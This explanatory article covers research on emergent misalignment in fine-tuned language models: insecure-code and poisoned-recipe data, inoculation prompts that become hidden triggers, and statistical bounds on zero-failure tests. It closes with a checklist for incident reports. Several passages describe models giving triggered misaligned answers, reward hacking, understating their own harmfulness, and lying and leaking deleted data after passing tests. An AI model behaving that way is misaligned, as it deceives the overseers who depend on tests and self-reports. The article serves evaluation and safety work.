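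Cutting insecure code from 90% to 20% of the training data lowered GPT-4o's misalignment rate in the code format by only 2.7 percentage points. Some misalignment remained when insecure code made up 5% of the data.

The averages also hide large differences between questions. On some questions, GPT-4o's misalignment appeared abruptly above a threshold share of insecure code. When the user offered to grant the model one wish, misalignment was highest at an intermediate share and lower at larger shares. This pattern is unlikely to be due to chance, because Dubiński and colleagues trained six models at each of three shares and the uncertainty ranges for the peak and the trough did not overlap. An investigator who tested only the wish question could have concluded that adding insecure code made the model safer.

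The cue can be a topic instead of a format. In another experiment, 20% of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip and 4.3% of the time when the user wanted to make quick money in the maritime industry.

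Later training on benign examples worked better. After 10,000 of them, a GPT-4o model that had first been trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers in the standard test. In the code format, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, mostly on two of the eight questions.

Dubiński and colleagues stress that the remedies still reduce harm, including when the cues are present. For GPT-4o trained only on insecure code, they cite rates of 20% on ordinary prompts and 65% on prompts that evoke coding. If the coding prompts are roughly comparable with the code format, 22.3% is a large improvement and 0.41% a very large one. A developer has good reason to use these remedies, but a good result on the standard test alone is not good reason to report that the tendency is gone.

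### The complement missing from the test set

In Rothman's terms, the insecure code gave the model one component of a sufficient cause, and the code format belongs to the causal complement, meaning the other components needed to produce the failure. How strong a cause appears depends on how common its complement is. The standard test lacked this complement, and repeating the same eight questions any number of times would not have supplied it.

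A developer can check the test by running it on a version of the model known to be bad. GPT-4o trained on 90% insecure code also passed the standard test, so a pass by the model trained on 20% is no evidence that diluting the insecure code helped. The code-format version of the test does distinguish the fine-tuned models from the original.

A developer who knows which data were bad can list their distinctive features, such as format, topic and recurring phrases, and add each one to the tests. Otherwise, the developer has to guess which features to test. Dubiński and colleagues doubt that anyone could search all possible cues. They also cite Anthropic research on a model that had learned to reward hack. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the model's misalignment in chat tests, but up to 70% remained in some tests where it acted as an agent.

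The problem also arises when developers train a model only on bad data. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* reports experiments with three models trained only on harmful examples, each with a trigger. Misalignment still became tied to the trigger.

### When the remedy creates a trigger

Inoculation prompting can add a new sufficient cause. In one experiment, the training data included 90 personal questions with answers that matched Hitler's biography, all with the same unusual formatting instruction. Without inoculation, models given that formatting instruction said their name was Hitler 31% of the time. Dubiński and colleagues then trained ten models with the inoculation prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character".

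| Share of answers naming Hitler | No system prompt | Inoculation prompt in the test |
|---|---|---|
| Models trained without inoculation | 31% | 0% |
| Models trained with inoculation | 1% or less in seven of ten | Nearly 100% |

The inoculation prompt almost always brought out the persona in models trained with it, but was harmless to models trained without it. So the remedy prevented the failure from occurring in one way but created another way for it to occur. Some prompts with the opposite meaning, such as "Never adopt any unexpected characters", also triggered the persona. With a different inoculation prompt, only close paraphrases did, so the result depends heavily on the wording.

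A trigger can look harmless. GPT-4.1 models trained on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" prompt gave misaligned answers when the system prompt described them as direct and honest. The original model and models trained on secure code did not.

A later change to the training data can also bring out a failure that inoculation seemed to prevent. Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on examples of reward hacking with an inoculation prompt. When tested with that prompt, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time, compared with 4.3% for the untrained model. When ordinary examples replaced 80% of the reward-hacking examples, the rate with the inoculation prompt rose to 15.7%, while the rate with a normal assistant prompt was only 4.5%. These are the highest rates each run reached during training, so they may overstate the final rates.

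#### Attempts to remove the trigger

Training a model on its own answers instead of another model's sometimes reduces misalignment. With an inoculation prompt about wrong trivia answers, it lowered GPT-4.1's misalignment rate under that prompt from 21.6% to 11.6%. In an experiment with insecure code for teaching, it lowered the rate under a classroom-style prompt from 8.0% to zero. In another trivia experiment, it made almost no difference for Qwen3-32B (15.1% against 16.1%).

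Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Inoculate Everything*, instead left the inoculation prompt off a small set of clean examples and gave them various other prompts. They also repeated the clean examples more often in training. This reduced the unwanted behaviour in all six setups, even under kinds of prompts absent from training. The models still showed the behaviour when a prompt explicitly asked for it.

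Using an invented word as the inoculation cue does not solve the problem either. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), every tested prompt containing the word raised misalignment. Negating the prompt or replacing the word with an English synonym often raised it too, though results varied widely between training runs.

Another approach is to train against the trigger directly. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) describes restoring the inoculation prompt and training the model to answer as it does without the prompt. The tests include paraphrases and general system prompts, which matters because a model might learn to ignore only the exact phrase.

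Studies of such remedies need a further control. According to *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, researchers can misread a result if a remedy changes how much the test prompts differ from the training prompts. Inoculation always does this, because the inoculation prompt appears in training but not in the test. As a control, researchers could train another model with an unrelated instruction and remove that instruction from the test too. If misalignment fell by the same amount, the meaning of the inoculation prompt would not explain its success.

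### Looking for the tendency itself

Measurements inside the network can help a developer choose which cues to test. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained two Qwen models on five sets of bad advice, using the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller model gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt. The 48.1% figure is hard to interpret alone because the prompt explicitly asks for malice.

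Their more useful result is that other prompts tended to bring back the bad behaviour more often when the model's activations just before it answered were closer to its activations on the training examples. The rank correlation was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, compared with 0.67 and 0.51 for similarity between the texts of the prompts. A developer could therefore screen thousands of prompts by their activations and run full tests on the closest matches. Kwon and colleagues note that these are only correlations, so low similarity does not prove that a prompt is safe.

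Asking the model whether it is still harmful is less reliable. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on wrong trivia answers and then on correct ones. On a scale from 0 to 1, average harmfulness rose from 0.07 to 0.71 after the wrong answers and fell to 0.43 after the correct ones. The models' own ratings of their harmfulness also fell after the correct answers, from 0.62 to 0.14, which would have made a partial repair look almost complete. The harmfulness score used the worst of ten answers to each prompt, which may explain some of the gap between the score and the ratings. The largest model's harmfulness score fell further than the average, to 0.18.

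A model can also pass tests of its answers and fail soon after an update. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) describe models that did well on tests of honesty and data deletion, but lied and leaked the deleted data after one training step on harmless examples. Their result shows that such models can exist, but it doesn't show that ordinary repairs produce them. A developer who plans to keep training a repaired model should repeat the tests after each update.

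### What zero failures can show

Suppose the airline tests the repaired chatbot and finds no wrongful refunds. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of no failures in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this chance would be 5%:

*upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.*

The approximation works well for *n* above about 30. It comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3.

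| Independent attempts without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this would allow in 100,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 5% | 5,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

The old chatbot offered wrongful refunds in 4% of conversations. Sixty clean conversations can't show that anything has improved, because the bound of 5% is higher than the old rate. An unchanged chatbot would pass this test about 9% of the time. If the developer tried ten useless fixes and tested each on 60 new conversations, there is about a 60% chance that at least one would pass, so the developer should confirm the chosen fix on fresh tests.

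The bound also requires the grader to detect every failure. If the grader detects only 80% of them, the bound rises to about 3/(0.8*n*), or 3.75/*n*.

#### Repeated prompts

A thousand answers are not a thousand independent attempts if they come from 20 conversations that the developer replayed 50 times each. A rough correction is

*effective number = n ÷ [1 + (m − 1) × ρ],*

where *m* is the number of answers per conversation. The correlation *ρ* runs from 0, if answers to the same conversation are no more alike than answers to different ones, to 1, if they always agree. With *ρ* at 0.2, the 1,000 answers are worth about 93, and the bound rises from 0.3% to 3.2%. A test without failures cannot reveal *ρ*, so the developer has to estimate it from earlier tests in which some answers failed.

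With three models per mixture, the standard test by Dubiński and colleagues collected 2,400 answers for each mixture, but to only eight questions. A model that never fails on eight randomly chosen questions could still fail on up to 31% of all questions. Three clean training runs are even weaker evidence about the training process, since up to 63% of runs could still produce a bad model. In the Hitler experiment, inoculation failed to suppress the persona in one of ten runs. If that is the true rate, a developer who trained only three models would have a 73% chance of seeing no failure.

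#### A changed deployment

The bound applies only to the kind of conversation the developer sampled. Suppose a model misbehaves in 22.3% of its answers in a code format and in no other answers, and 1% of current users ask for that format. Its overall failure rate is then about 0.22%. A thousand randomly chosen requests would produce no failures about 11% of the time, and the developer could then correctly report a bound of 0.3%.

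If a software company adopts the model and uses the code format for every request, the failure rate will be 22.3%, about 74 times the bound. The bound was calculated correctly, but for a different population of requests. The developer would have learned more by testing the code format separately, since 300 attempts without a failure would have put the bound for that format at 1%.

### A checklist for readers of incident reports

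1. Which of the four claims does the word "fixed" make, and does the report give evidence for that one?
2. Did the developer define the failure broadly enough to notice a substitute, such as vouchers in place of refunds?
3. Did the old version fail the same tests?
4. Did the tests recreate the conditions of the original failure and vary them, including cues from any suspect training data?
5. Did the developer also test the model with its filters and corrective prompts switched off?
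6. How many different prompts and training runs did the tests include, and what is the upper bound?
7. Did the developer confirm the fix on tests that played no part in choosing it?
8. Did other changes go out at the same time? If so, did the developer test the supposed cause separately?
9. Which changes to the model, its tools or its users would make the developer repeat the tests?

A report can describe a useful fix without satisfying every item. If the developer blocks a failure with a filter, the answer to the fifth question doesn't have to be reassuring, but customers should know that they depend on the filter.

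### Wordings for claims of different strength

The figures in these examples are invented.

| Evidence | Wording that it supports |
|---|---|
| The developer has inspected the training data | "We removed the old transcripts from the training data. We have not yet measured the effect." |
| A filter works, but the model has not changed | "A filter now blocks most wrongful refunds. The model still drafts them about as often as before." |
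| Tests on typical conversations are clean | "We found no wrongful refunds in 3,000 different conversations sampled from June. For similar conversations, the rate is probably below 0.1%." |
| Retraining without the factor reduces the failure | "Removing only the transcripts lowered the rate from 40 to 15 per 1,000, averaged over five training runs. The remaining failures have other causes." |
| Tests that supply the complement are clean | "With the filter off and the lookup tool failing, the old model offered wrongful refunds in 570 of 3,000 conversations and the new one in none. We have not tested other tool failures." |
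| The developer has removed a necessary cause | "The chatbot can no longer send messages about refunds, and staff now write them all. It cannot offer a wrongful refund while this restriction works." |
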